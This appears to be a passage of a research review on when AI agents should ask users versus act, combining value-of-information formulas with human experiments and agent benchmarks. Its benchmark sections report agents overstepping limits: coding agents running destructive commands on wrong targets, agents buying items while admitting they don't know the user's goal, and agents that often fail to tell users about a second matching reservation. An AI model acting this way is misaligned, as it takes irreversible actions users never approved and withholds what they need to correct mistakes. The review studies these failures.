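Here c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ is how sharply they respond to regret. People who don't ask choose among the three answers, favoring those with higher expected utility.

Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated these values from participants' choices. ε was 0.49 when the customer's goal was uncertain and 0.17 otherwise. The burden δ was 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one, with τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18. With the long menu and an uncertain goal, the better short list is worth 0.51 and the full list 0.68, so the full list is the best answer, with a regret of 0.32. Then τ(0.32 − 0.18) is about 0.50, and the chance of asking is 62%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

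| Menu | Customer's goal | Best answer | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Uncertain | Full list | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long | Fairly clear | Short list | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short | Uncertain | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Fairly clear | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |

With the short menu, the full list is the best answer either way, so uncertainty about the customer drops out of the calculation.

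The response to regret is fairly weak. Expected regret almost triples between the bottom row and the top one, but the chance of asking rises only from 44% to 62%. With these values, even someone with nothing to lose by acting would ask 34% of the time, whereas an agent following the VoI rule never would. (That figure is an extrapolation, because no condition in the experiment had zero regret.)

The model matched how often people asked, with a predictive p-value of about 0.48, where values near 0.5 indicate a good fit. It clearly did not fit the full set of choices, for which the value was 0.003. One reason is that participants tended to pick whichever kind of drink the story had mentioned last, a tendency the model does not include.

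Versions of the model that left out uncertainty (ε = 0) or the burden of a long answer (δ = 0) fitted much worse. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because in both versions some answer is always perfect, so expected regret is always zero and the model predicts the same rate of asking in all four conditions. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't test a rule that simply added uncertainty and effort together, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

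### Cabinets and sledgehammers

The second experiment had 120 participants, two of whom were excluded for failing attention checks. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open each cabinet, ask which one held the pots, or respond in some other way. In other scenarios, it was unclear how to do something or by when. In half of the conditions, a mistake would be much more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

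People rated asking about 20 points higher when there was some uncertainty than when there was none, but more uncertainty did not raise the rating further. When mistakes had worse consequences, the rating for asking rose by 4.5 points and the ratings for acting directly fell by 6.6.

A threshold rule can produce this jump and plateau. If a mistake loses L and the cabinets are equally likely, the expected regret from guessing is L/2 with two cabinets and 2L/3 with three, so anyone who considers asking less bad than losing L/2 should ask in both cases. The design probably contributed to the jump too, since "Which cabinet are the pots in?" is an odd question in a kitchen with one cabinet. Ratings for direct action kept falling as uncertainty rose, but participants rated each possible action separately, so some of that fall may be only because they had more actions to divide their ratings among.

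The effect of stakes is harder to reconcile with the theory. Uncertainty should have mattered more when mistakes were serious, but it raised the rating for asking by 21 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 19 in the low-stakes ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Opening the wrong cabinet wastes a few seconds, about as long as asking a question takes. Perhaps people were so willing to ask because the questions were hypothetical, so asking took no time and annoyed nobody. Neither experiment varied the burden of asking, so they test only one side of the comparison a VoI agent makes. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest varying it through time pressure or social setting, since asking a superior can make someone look incompetent.

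### Pricing wasted time against a broken door

Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the first experiment. Applying it to the second would require measuring very different kinds of losses on a single scale, and they see no obvious way to do that. Listing too many drinks wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible.

The earlier examples avoided this difficulty by choosing a unit: minutes for the deleted file, dollars for Horvitz's interruptions, and points for Dong and colleagues' diagnoses. Minutes are a good measure of the loss when someone can rewrite a deleted draft, but a bad one when the file is the only copy of a family photograph, which no amount of time will replace.

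Still, anyone who decides whether to ask is implicitly weighing the possible damage against the burden of a question. Suppose a person asks when there is a 1% chance of breaking the wrong door but goes ahead when the chance is 0.1%. By the rule (1 − p)L > c, they are treating the damage as equal to somewhere between 100 and 1,000 questions. An experimenter could measure this ratio by varying the probability of a mistake, without asking anyone how many minutes a door is worth. The measurement would be useful only if people gave similar ratios across scenarios, and the small effect of stakes in the second experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. A designer could instead set a limit on the probability of irreversible harm, but choosing between 1% and 0.1% would still require weighing the harm against the burden of asking.

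### Battleship with questions

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) paid people according to how well they chose, whereas participants making imagined choices have nothing at stake. They paired 42 people for 126 games of a cooperative version of Battleship, in which a "captain" looks for four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. Captains had up to 40 shots and 15 questions. Each hit added 20 cents to the bonus, each miss subtracted 10 cents, and questions were free.

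The researchers then had three language models play captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 answering the questions. The score in the next table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers would be wrong, which limits a question's information gain to 0.53 bits.

| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Questions with no information | Score |
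|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.9 | 0.24 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.30 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |

Llama 4 Scout tended to use up its questions at the start of the game. People and GPT-5 asked several early and kept some for later, when they could ask about a ship they had partly uncovered. People varied a great deal. Some alternated between questions and shots, and others collected information before taking their first shot. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher.

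The program in the last row fires at whichever square is most likely to hold a ship, given the hits and misses so far. It asked no questions and did as well as people, so people's eight questions only made up for their less accurate shooting.

### What Bayesian inference added

Grand and colleagues gave the models a program that keeps a large sample of possible boards and reweights them after every answer. It can improve a captain's play in three ways. It can choose the most informative of several questions that the model proposes, pick the shot most likely to hit, and decide whether to ask or shoot. For the last of these, let h be the chance that the best shot hits now and h′ the expected chance after an answer. The captain asks when

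0.95 h′ > h.

If the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting, a question must raise that chance above 42.1% to be worth asking. The rule looks one step ahead and discounts the shot after the question by 5%, instead of subtracting a penalty for asking. It values an answer by its effect on the next shot, as VoI does, but the program chooses which question to ask by information gain.

| Score | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
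|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| With chosen questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| With chosen shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| With both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| With both and the ask-or-shoot rule | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Most of the improvement came from better shots. Choosing better questions nearly doubled the information that Llama got from each one, but its score hardly changed because it couldn't turn the answers into good shots. When the program chose the shots, the score rose from 0.614 with no questions to 0.685 with Llama's own questions and 0.741 with the most informative of Llama's suggestions.

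The ask-or-shoot rule added only 0.02 to 0.03. With it, both models used almost all of their 15 questions but spread them over the game. That makes sense when questions are free, and people should also have used the seven they left over if their time had been worth nothing. If a question and its answer took half a minute, then at the $12 to $15 an hour that participants earned, that time was worth 10 to 12 cents, about as much as avoiding one miss.

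With all three additions, Llama won 82% of its matches against people, up from 8%, and 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. The winner was the captain who sank the ships in fewer shots, regardless of how many questions they asked, so these win rates are weak evidence of how well an agent would serve a user who minds being interrupted. Valerio Pepe, one of the researchers, told MIT News that expert players were still hard for all the models to beat (*Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”*, 2026). The method also needs a program that generates possible boards, which is much easier to write for Battleship than for an open-ended request.

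### Whether agents should copy people

In *Do people ask good questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) found that participants in an earlier Battleship task wrote useful questions but rarely the best ones. When participants judged questions they hadn't written, however, they strongly preferred the best ones. People may therefore be more useful as raters of an agent's questions than as examples of how to write them.

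People also misjudge how much to ask. *Active information sampling in health and disease* (Attaallah, Petitet and Husain, 2025) reviews experiments in which people could gather evidence before deciding. Participants often gathered too much when evidence was expensive and too little when it was cheap or free. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), for example, an ideal Bayesian evaluator would always have bought at least three pieces of information about a candidate, but participants bought fewer in 54% of cases. Participants who had to take the information earned more, even after subtracting its price. An agent that copied this pattern would ask too much when its user was busy and too little when the user had time to spare.

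Attaallah and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not be a mistake. People may stop early because they are tired or bored, or could earn more by moving on, and they may continue because they are curious. These are reasonable grounds for a person's own choices, but an agent's questions should depend on the user's time and patience.

A person's good decision about when to ask may not suit an agent that is unsure about different things. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, studied a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another redraws it. When the opening instruction left out an object's size, only about 6% of players asked about it. The researchers then built a small drawing model that could ask about sizes. It got 76.9% of sizes right without asking, 77.3% when it asked at the points where people had, and 82% to 87% when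 it asked because its own uncertainty was high. It asked more questions in the last case, but even at equal numbers of questions, using its own uncertainty worked better than imitating people's timing, which did little better than asking at random.

Sometimes people are right not to ask. In the Minecraft dialogues that Madge and colleagues analysed, much of the ambiguous wording was harmless. In "that's perfect", for instance, "that" could refer to several things, but the builder would do the same in each case. People asked more about gaps in the task, such as a missing colour, and sometimes about what was coming next ("are we repeating the pattern?"). They asked about none of the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the scene, whereas Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five. The study didn't measure whether those questions would have helped.

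Conversations between people are still a useful benchmark for how well an agent and its user understand each other. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that language-model assistants asked for clarification much less often than their users had to correct a misunderstanding. In a comparison set of conversations between people, such corrections made up only 3% of the acts the researchers labelled. An agent could aim for a similarly low correction rate without asking at the same moments a person would.

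## Whether trained agents respond to stakes and reversibility

Most agents in use don't calculate the value of a question. Their training determines whether they ask or proceed at each step. Under the rule p < 1 − c/L, a good agent should still ask more often as the stakes L rise, which they do when an action is irreversible, and as it becomes less sure what the user wants. If questions become more of a burden to the user, it should ask fewer of them. People were only slightly more willing to ask when mistakes became more serious, so models trained largely on human writing may not follow the rule.

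### Pairs of requests that differ in one feature

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days. Another version is identical except that the agent proposes deleting the thumbnail permanently.

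The benchmark has 48 such pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user can undo the action, how costly a mistake would be, whether other people will see the result, and whether the user requested the action. To test the last feature, Pochampally has the agent propose moving a meeting to 3 pm when the user has asked either for that change or only to hear about calendar conflicts. Each model judged every scenario five times. The table shows how many percentage points each model's act rate fell when the feature changed.

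| Model | Can't be undone | Higher stakes | Others will see it | Not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 8.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.3 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
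| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26.7 | 41.7 | 10.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.7 | 53.3 | −1.7 | 90.0 |

All ten models acted less often when the user couldn't undo the action, and nine acted less often when the stakes were higher, as the theory predicts. Flash-Lite's act rate didn't change on any of the 12 stakes pairs, while Opus 4.8's fell by 65 points. Visibility to other people made little difference to any model.

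The individual figures are rough. With only 12 pairs per feature, the 95% interval for Sol's response to stakes runs from 18 to 67 points. Pochampally also found that 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs changed something besides the intended feature, such as whether the task could succeed. On the remaining pairs, Sol's response to stakes fell from 41.7 to 12.0 points, while Sonnet 5's rose to 76.0 and Opus 4.8's to 100. The evidence that the models tend to hold back when more is at stake therefore looks stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them.

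The models might also have reacted to alarming words instead of actual consequences. To check, Pochampally wrote 24 scenarios that varied wording and consequences separately, for example by using "permanently delete" or "remove" for either a disposable cache file or a thesis. The models responded mostly to the consequences. Averaged over the ten models, the wording changed the act rate by 1 to 10 points, while the consequences changed it by 28 points for files and 94 for code, though by only 1 for emails.

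### A keyword rule that agreed with people

Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios. At least two of them agreed on 149 of the 156. The majority chose acting in 69 scenarios and asking for permission in 71. The models matched the majority in 51% to 73% of cases.

To test how much such agreement shows about an agent, Pochampally wrote a simple rule after seeing the benchmark. The rule asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information. Otherwise, it asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. It matched the students' majority in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models' act rates moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of them. Flash-Lite, the model that ignored the stakes, had the highest agreement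 of all. A high agreement score is therefore poor evidence that an agent weighs the consequences of its actions.

Changing decisions in more pairs isn't necessarily better, however, because higher stakes don't always alter the right decision. In the file example, an agent that is 90% sure should ask both when a mistake would waste one hour and when it would waste ten. The students' majority favoured acting in only 10% of the low-stakes versions, so higher stakes could change few of their majority decisions. Their votes moved in the expected direction in 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any model, though three votes can miss small shifts that five trials would detect.

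The wording of the question also affects how often models act. Pochampally presented the same choice in five formats, and act rates changed by 4.2 to 52.5 points, depending on the model. For GPT-OSS-20B, rewriting the options in the style of a policy document had about as much effect as raising the stakes. Opus 4.8 had the smallest shift between formats and the largest response to stakes, so its caution is less likely to come from the wording.

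### Asking less when carrying out the task

In all these tests, the model judged an action that someone else had proposed. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out themselves, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. Every model asked for the user's approval less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell from 19.2% to 15.8% for Sol, from 32.5% to 20.0% for Sonnet 5, and from 47.5% to 4.2% for Flash-Lite, which had been the most cautious model when judging and was now among the least cautious.

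The cause of this drop is unclear, because the experiment changed several things at once. The judging prompt described permission as a reason to hold back. The task prompt never mentioned permission, although the agent could always ask a question. The agent also had to devise its own action, so it could have made a question unnecessary by choosing something safer, such as using the holding folder in the file example. But this can explain little of the drop, since two reviewers judged that about 95% of the calls to the expected tool did what the original proposal would have done. A test in which models judge proposed actions may therefore overstate how often a deployed agent will check with its user.

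The models performed much better and more consistently when given a written rule than when they had to set their own threshold for asking. In one example, a policy allows an agent to reschedule a meeting if everyone attending is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Pochampally tested Sonnet 5, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna on 96 such cases. Each model's accuracy, averaged between the cases where it should act and the cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. Their only errors were asking needlessly. They also made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from a retail customer-service benchmark.

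### Is permission a kind of information?

In a value-of-information model, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Pochampally treats permission as a separate reason to ask, one that can apply even when the agent knows every relevant fact. Suppose a user asks an agent to report calendar conflicts, and the agent is 99.9% sure they would like one meeting moved. If wrongly moving it would waste an hour, the expected loss is 0.06 minutes, far less than the half minute a question takes. Under the value-of-information rule, the agent should move the meeting. The user may still object that the decision wasn't the agent's to make, even if they would have moved the meeting themselves.

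The formula can represent this objection if acting without permission has a loss of its own, W, even when the result is what the user wanted. The agent should then ask when

W + (1 − p)L > c.

If W is greater than c, the agent should ask even when p = 1. The agent learns nothing new from the user's "yes" in that case, but the "yes" removes W. This version still allows exceptions that a strict requirement to get permission would rule out. If a pipe has burst and the owner is asleep on a plane, the harm from waiting for an answer may exceed W, so a household agent should shut off the water.

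The models in *DelegationBench* behaved as if permission were close to a strict requirement. Their act rates fell by 78 to 100 points when the user hadn't requested the action. The students' votes to act fell much less, from 81% to 53%, and a majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 cases. They may have inferred that someone who asks about calendar conflicts would be glad to have one fixed.

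Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, combine information and permission in one standard. An agent may act on an assumption if its tools have shown that the assumption is true, or if the user has settled the matter. It may also act if the user has explicitly authorised the action despite the doubt, or if the agent discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the action. Explicit authorisation doesn't make the agent surer of the facts, but it means the user has accepted the risk.

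A single question often asks for both permission and information. When agents stopped to ask in Pochampally's tool tests, the reply was always "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents then went ahead after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only 75% of questions that also asked for information and 33% of questions about timing, because a plain "yes" doesn't answer a question such as when to send an email. In a separate test where both permission and a fact were missing, all 51 replies that looked like pure requests for permission also mentioned the missing fact.

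A recorded "yes" may not be real consent. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the person was informed or free to refuse. Authorising a procedure in advance saves repeated questions, but permission to tidy a calendar doesn't extend to tidying a bank account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's actions can affect people who never dealt with it. For example, a user's approval to move a meeting doesn't show that the other attendees have agreed.

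### Dangerous commands with unclear targets

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on DevOps tasks, which involve building, releasing and running software. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 types of task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each type, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread (the "blast radius"). The agents worked in isolated copies of a system, with no human approving their commands. A program then compared the system before and after to see what they had changed.

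The table compares the clearest or safest version of each feature with the least clear or most dangerous. Results are averaged over five combinations of model and agent software. "Safe" means the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

| Feature | Act rate | Safe, when the agent acted | Wrong target, when the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action less clear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
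| Target less clear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Wider blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

The agents responded to uncertainty in the predicted direction, but far too weakly. When the target was least clear, they still acted in 60% of runs, and three-quarters of those actions hit a wrong target. An agent with a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly should guess only if being asked a question is more than three-quarters as bad for the user as a mistake. Few people would consider a question that bad when the mistake is losing a production database.

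The blast radius barely affected whether the agents acted. This is partly reasonable because the average includes instructions that clearly identify the action and the target. If an engineer asks for a specific production service to be restarted, a large blast radius alone doesn't give the agent anything to ask about. Under the theory, blast radius should matter more when the target is unclear, and averaging over all the instructions can hide that effect.

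Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target leads to questions because it gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. A larger blast radius signals danger but doesn't reveal a missing fact, so the natural question is whether the user really wants to go ahead, which is closer to a request for permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 42% of runs when the blast radius was small and 47% when it was large.

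How often an agent asked depended much more on the model and the software around it. Haiku asked in 38% to 45% of runs, while DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2%. Codex 5.1 mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex provides a dedicated way to ask the user. (The abstract of *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gives 55.8% to 67.8% as the share of all runs that went beyond what the user intended. The detailed results show that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, it was 27% to 46%.)

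### When the agent can see that it might be wrong

The models in UnderSpecBench were mostly small or are now old. Zhao and colleagues compared 36 earlier models with three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A typical request was to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, an irreversible action. In most conditions, two reservations matched that name, and the researchers varied how much of this the search tool revealed.

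| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

Most of the earlier models could report the count correctly when asked, but many still cancelled the reservation in view. The newest models always looked up the second reservation and then never acted. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort had a similar effect. On this test, the newest models responded to uncertainty almost exactly as they should.

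The last row shows the limit of any rule for asking. If the tool gives no sign of a second reservation, the agent has no reason to doubt its choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that when an agent's lookups can't distinguish one matching record from two, it is equally likely to act before asking in both cases, so the fix has to come from the tool. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail test, and when the lookup returned that customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, task completion stayed close to its level with only one such customer.

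The user's statements also affected how models treated the evidence. Some requests were to delete something, such as a folder, that still contained one item according to the tool's count. Earlier models that reliably acted when there was no conflict went ahead 67% of the time if the user said nothing about the contents, but 28% if the user wrongly said the folder was empty, apparently because the false statement gave them something to check. But when the user wrongly said that only one reservation existed, the rate of acting on the one in view rose from 65% to 78%.

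Zhao and colleagues also tested reversibility by telling 13 of the earlier models that they could undo the action and giving them a tool to do it. Models that had previously held back now acted more often, as the theory predicts. But an undo tool limits the damage only if someone notices the mistake in time. Twelve models acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the other reservation in at most half of those runs, so users often lacked the information they needed to reverse a mistake.

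### Acting without knowing the task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested agents under extreme uncertainty by stopping recorded runs partway through and replacing the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, what was in front of it and what it could do next, and its instructions allowed it to ask for clarification. Five models each responded ten times to each of 400 situations from simulated households, science experiments and an online shop.

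GPT-5.6 Sol proceeded in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the experiments and 95% in the shop. Qwen3 32B never asked in the shop. The most important factor was whether the surroundings made the next step obvious. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious, such as when it was holding an object in front of a closed cupboard, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

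Some of these actions were harmless. Opening a cupboard is useful for many tasks and easy to undo, so an agent may reasonably look around before asking. Buying something in a shop without asking is harder to justify. In one case, Qwen3.5 Plus noted that it didn't know the user's goal, reasoned that it must have chosen grey curtains earlier for a reason, and bought them. The inference has some merit, because the earlier steps came from a run in which the agent did know the task. But asking about the curtains would have been far less trouble than buying the wrong ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted 960 times in the shop, and in 920 of those responses it acknowledged that it lacked the user's requirements but took an action that depended on guessing them.

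Liu and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this. A model trained on recorded runs can often predict the next action from the situation alone, without using the task description. They fine-tuned several smaller models, then gave them new tasks for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models became more likely to repeat the recorded action as training went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

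A modified training method that penalises a model for becoming less sensitive to changes in the task reduced this behaviour in Qwen3 8B and raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. The training experiments used open models, so they may not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol carried on.

### When beliefs don't reach behaviour

A model that says it doesn't know the task and then buys something has a problem that a better estimate of uncertainty wouldn't solve. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure this problem by splitting expected regret into two parts:

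expected regret = [V(b) − EU(a)] + EVPI,

where a is the action the agent took and V(b) is the value of the best one available. The expression in brackets is the *belief–action gap*, which is zero for an agent that always takes the best action it knows of. Otherwise, part of the regret comes from a poor choice, and the agent could avoid that part without asking anything.

The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid world, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The table gives averages over 3,194 decisions, in the units of those inferred values.

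| | Expected regret | Belief–action gap | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to move at once | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| After reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |

When the model had to move immediately, about two-thirds of its regret came from the belief–action gap. Reasoning cut the gap by over 40%, although the estimated beliefs became less precise. An agent that treated its whole expected regret as the value of a perfect answer would overestimate the value of asking, because some of that regret comes from failing to use what it already knows.

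These estimates are indirect. The whole grid was visible, so the model had no real need to ask. The researchers' best guess at where the model thought it was matched its true position only 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Their account of its values predicted 45% of its moves after reasoning, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the gap may therefore be measurement error. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved towards it.

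More capable models seem to act more consistently with their beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. The models answered 16 questions about each case, some by giving a probability and others by making a decision with a stated threshold, stated penalties for errors or a bet. A 33% threshold, for example, is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

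The researchers then tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict its other answers. For the most capable models, it predicted them with a ranking accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. These models came close to applying a threshold to one underlying belief, even for kinds of decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit their predictions. Weaker models were much less consistent. None of the decisions involved using tools or asking a user, so the result shows that capable models can take stakes into account when they are stated, but not that they do so when nobody states them.

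### Telling the agent the probabilities and costs

There is less evidence on whether agents ask fewer questions as the penalty for asking grows. GPT-4.1 barely reduced its questions in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Ding and colleagues tested a related choice, in which an agent could run a check or a search before answering, but each one reduced its reward.

In a game with a prize in one of several boxes, Qwen3 8B followed the best policy in 23% of games when it had the cost of checking a box but not the probability that each box held the prize. When it also had the probabilities, it followed the best policy in 94% of games, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the best policy's 0.649. The 23% is partly due to the missing information, since the best policy can't be calculated without the probabilities. The 94% shows that even a small model can do the calculation once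 it has the numbers, though it had to reason first. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model could search for information before answering a factual question. Without reasoning, it searched 98% of the time, regardless of the penalty for searching. With reasoning, it searched less but still responded only weakly to the penalty. After Ding and colleagues gave it a calibrated estimate of its chance of answering correctly without searching, it searched more when the penalty was low and less when it was high. Its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

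In the other task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test its assumptions first or run its code straight away, and the researchers varied which carried the larger penalty. They trained one agent with reinforcement learning on a reward that subtracted these penalties. It earned more than an untrained agent, but it still always tested first, even when running the code would have revealed the format at a smaller penalty. A second agent, which also received estimated probabilities for each format, varied its first step with the penalties and averaged a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent.

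## What developers tell their agents and what usage records show

Ding and colleagues gave their agents probabilities and penalties as numbers, whereas companies that sell agents mostly express the trade-off in words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including when they should ask. The passages below come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI published a new version a year later, organized around five values such as faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update changed some default behaviors, so the current wording may differ. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

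Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the company's Claude models the general aim of being exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe actions. Helpfulness and safety can conflict when a request is unclear. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. That description addresses p, the probability that the agent's best guess is right, but not the stakes, L, or the cost of asking, c.

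### The threshold in words

OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", which is close to the rule p < 1 − c/L. The table puts this and related passages into the model's notation. As before, k is the cost of a correction and D is the damage that remains after it.

| What the assistant should do | In the model's terms | What OpenAI leaves open |
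|---|---|---|
| Weigh a wrong assumption against the bother of a question | Compare L with c | The size and units of both |
| Look in files or on the web before asking | Raise p without interrupting the user | How long to search |
| State a minor assumption and let the user correct it | Pay k only when the guess is wrong | Which assumptions are minor |
| Minimize expected irreversible costs when goals are unclear | Reduce (1 − p)D | How much delay this is worth |
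| Prefer reversible steps, and make backups | Reduce L | How much extra work to do |
| Confirm actions that the request doesn't clearly imply | Ask whatever p, L and c are | What counts as clearly implied |

Read literally, the fourth row would make an agent ask about every irreversible action, because it omits c. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly, and says that no single mechanical rule covers them.

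OpenAI also says that the assistant should usually attempt a task unless the loss from a wrong assumption would be too high or the task is too ambiguous. This sets separate limits on L and p, whereas the value-of-information rule multiplies the loss by the chance of error. Suppose a question takes half a minute, and an agent asks only when a mistake would waste more than an hour or when it is less than 70% sure what the user wants. If it is 80% sure and a mistake would waste 30 minutes, it proceeds, although the expected loss of 6 minutes is twelve times the time a question takes. If it is 60% sure and a mistake would waste one minute, it asks, although the expected loss of 0.4 minutes is less than the time a question takes.

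The examples in the Spec are more precise than its general guidance. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. OpenAI counts asking first as a violation. But if someone asks for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it remembers that the user supports one of them. A wrong guess wastes a little reading time in both cases, so they differ mainly in p, the probability that the guess is right. If a correction is twice as much trouble as a question, the threshold 1 − c/k is 0.5, so the assistant should answer if it is 80% sure of New York and ask if it is 40% sure of a team.

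In another example, a developer wants some code translated and tells the assistant to output only code. Asking where the code will run is a violation here too. A program may be reading the output, in which case nobody would see the question.

### Whose time counts

OpenAI counts the user's time and any delay as downsides of asking a question. It doesn't say whether the user's time means only the time spent replying or also the time needed to get back to other work. If a mistake would waste an hour and a question takes half a minute, the agent should be at least 99.2% sure before it acts without asking. If the interruption takes ten minutes, that threshold falls to 83%. An agent that is 90% sure should ask in the first case and act in the second.

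OpenAI tells the assistant to prefer steps that cause little disruption to the user and to other people, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Suppose an agent might send a meeting invitation to the wrong 40 people, each of whom would spend half a minute on it. The mistake would waste 20 minutes if their time counts in full, and almost none if only the user's time counts. If the agent is 90% likely to have the right people (p = 0.9), the expected loss is two minutes or almost nothing, so whether it should ask first depends on whose time it counts.

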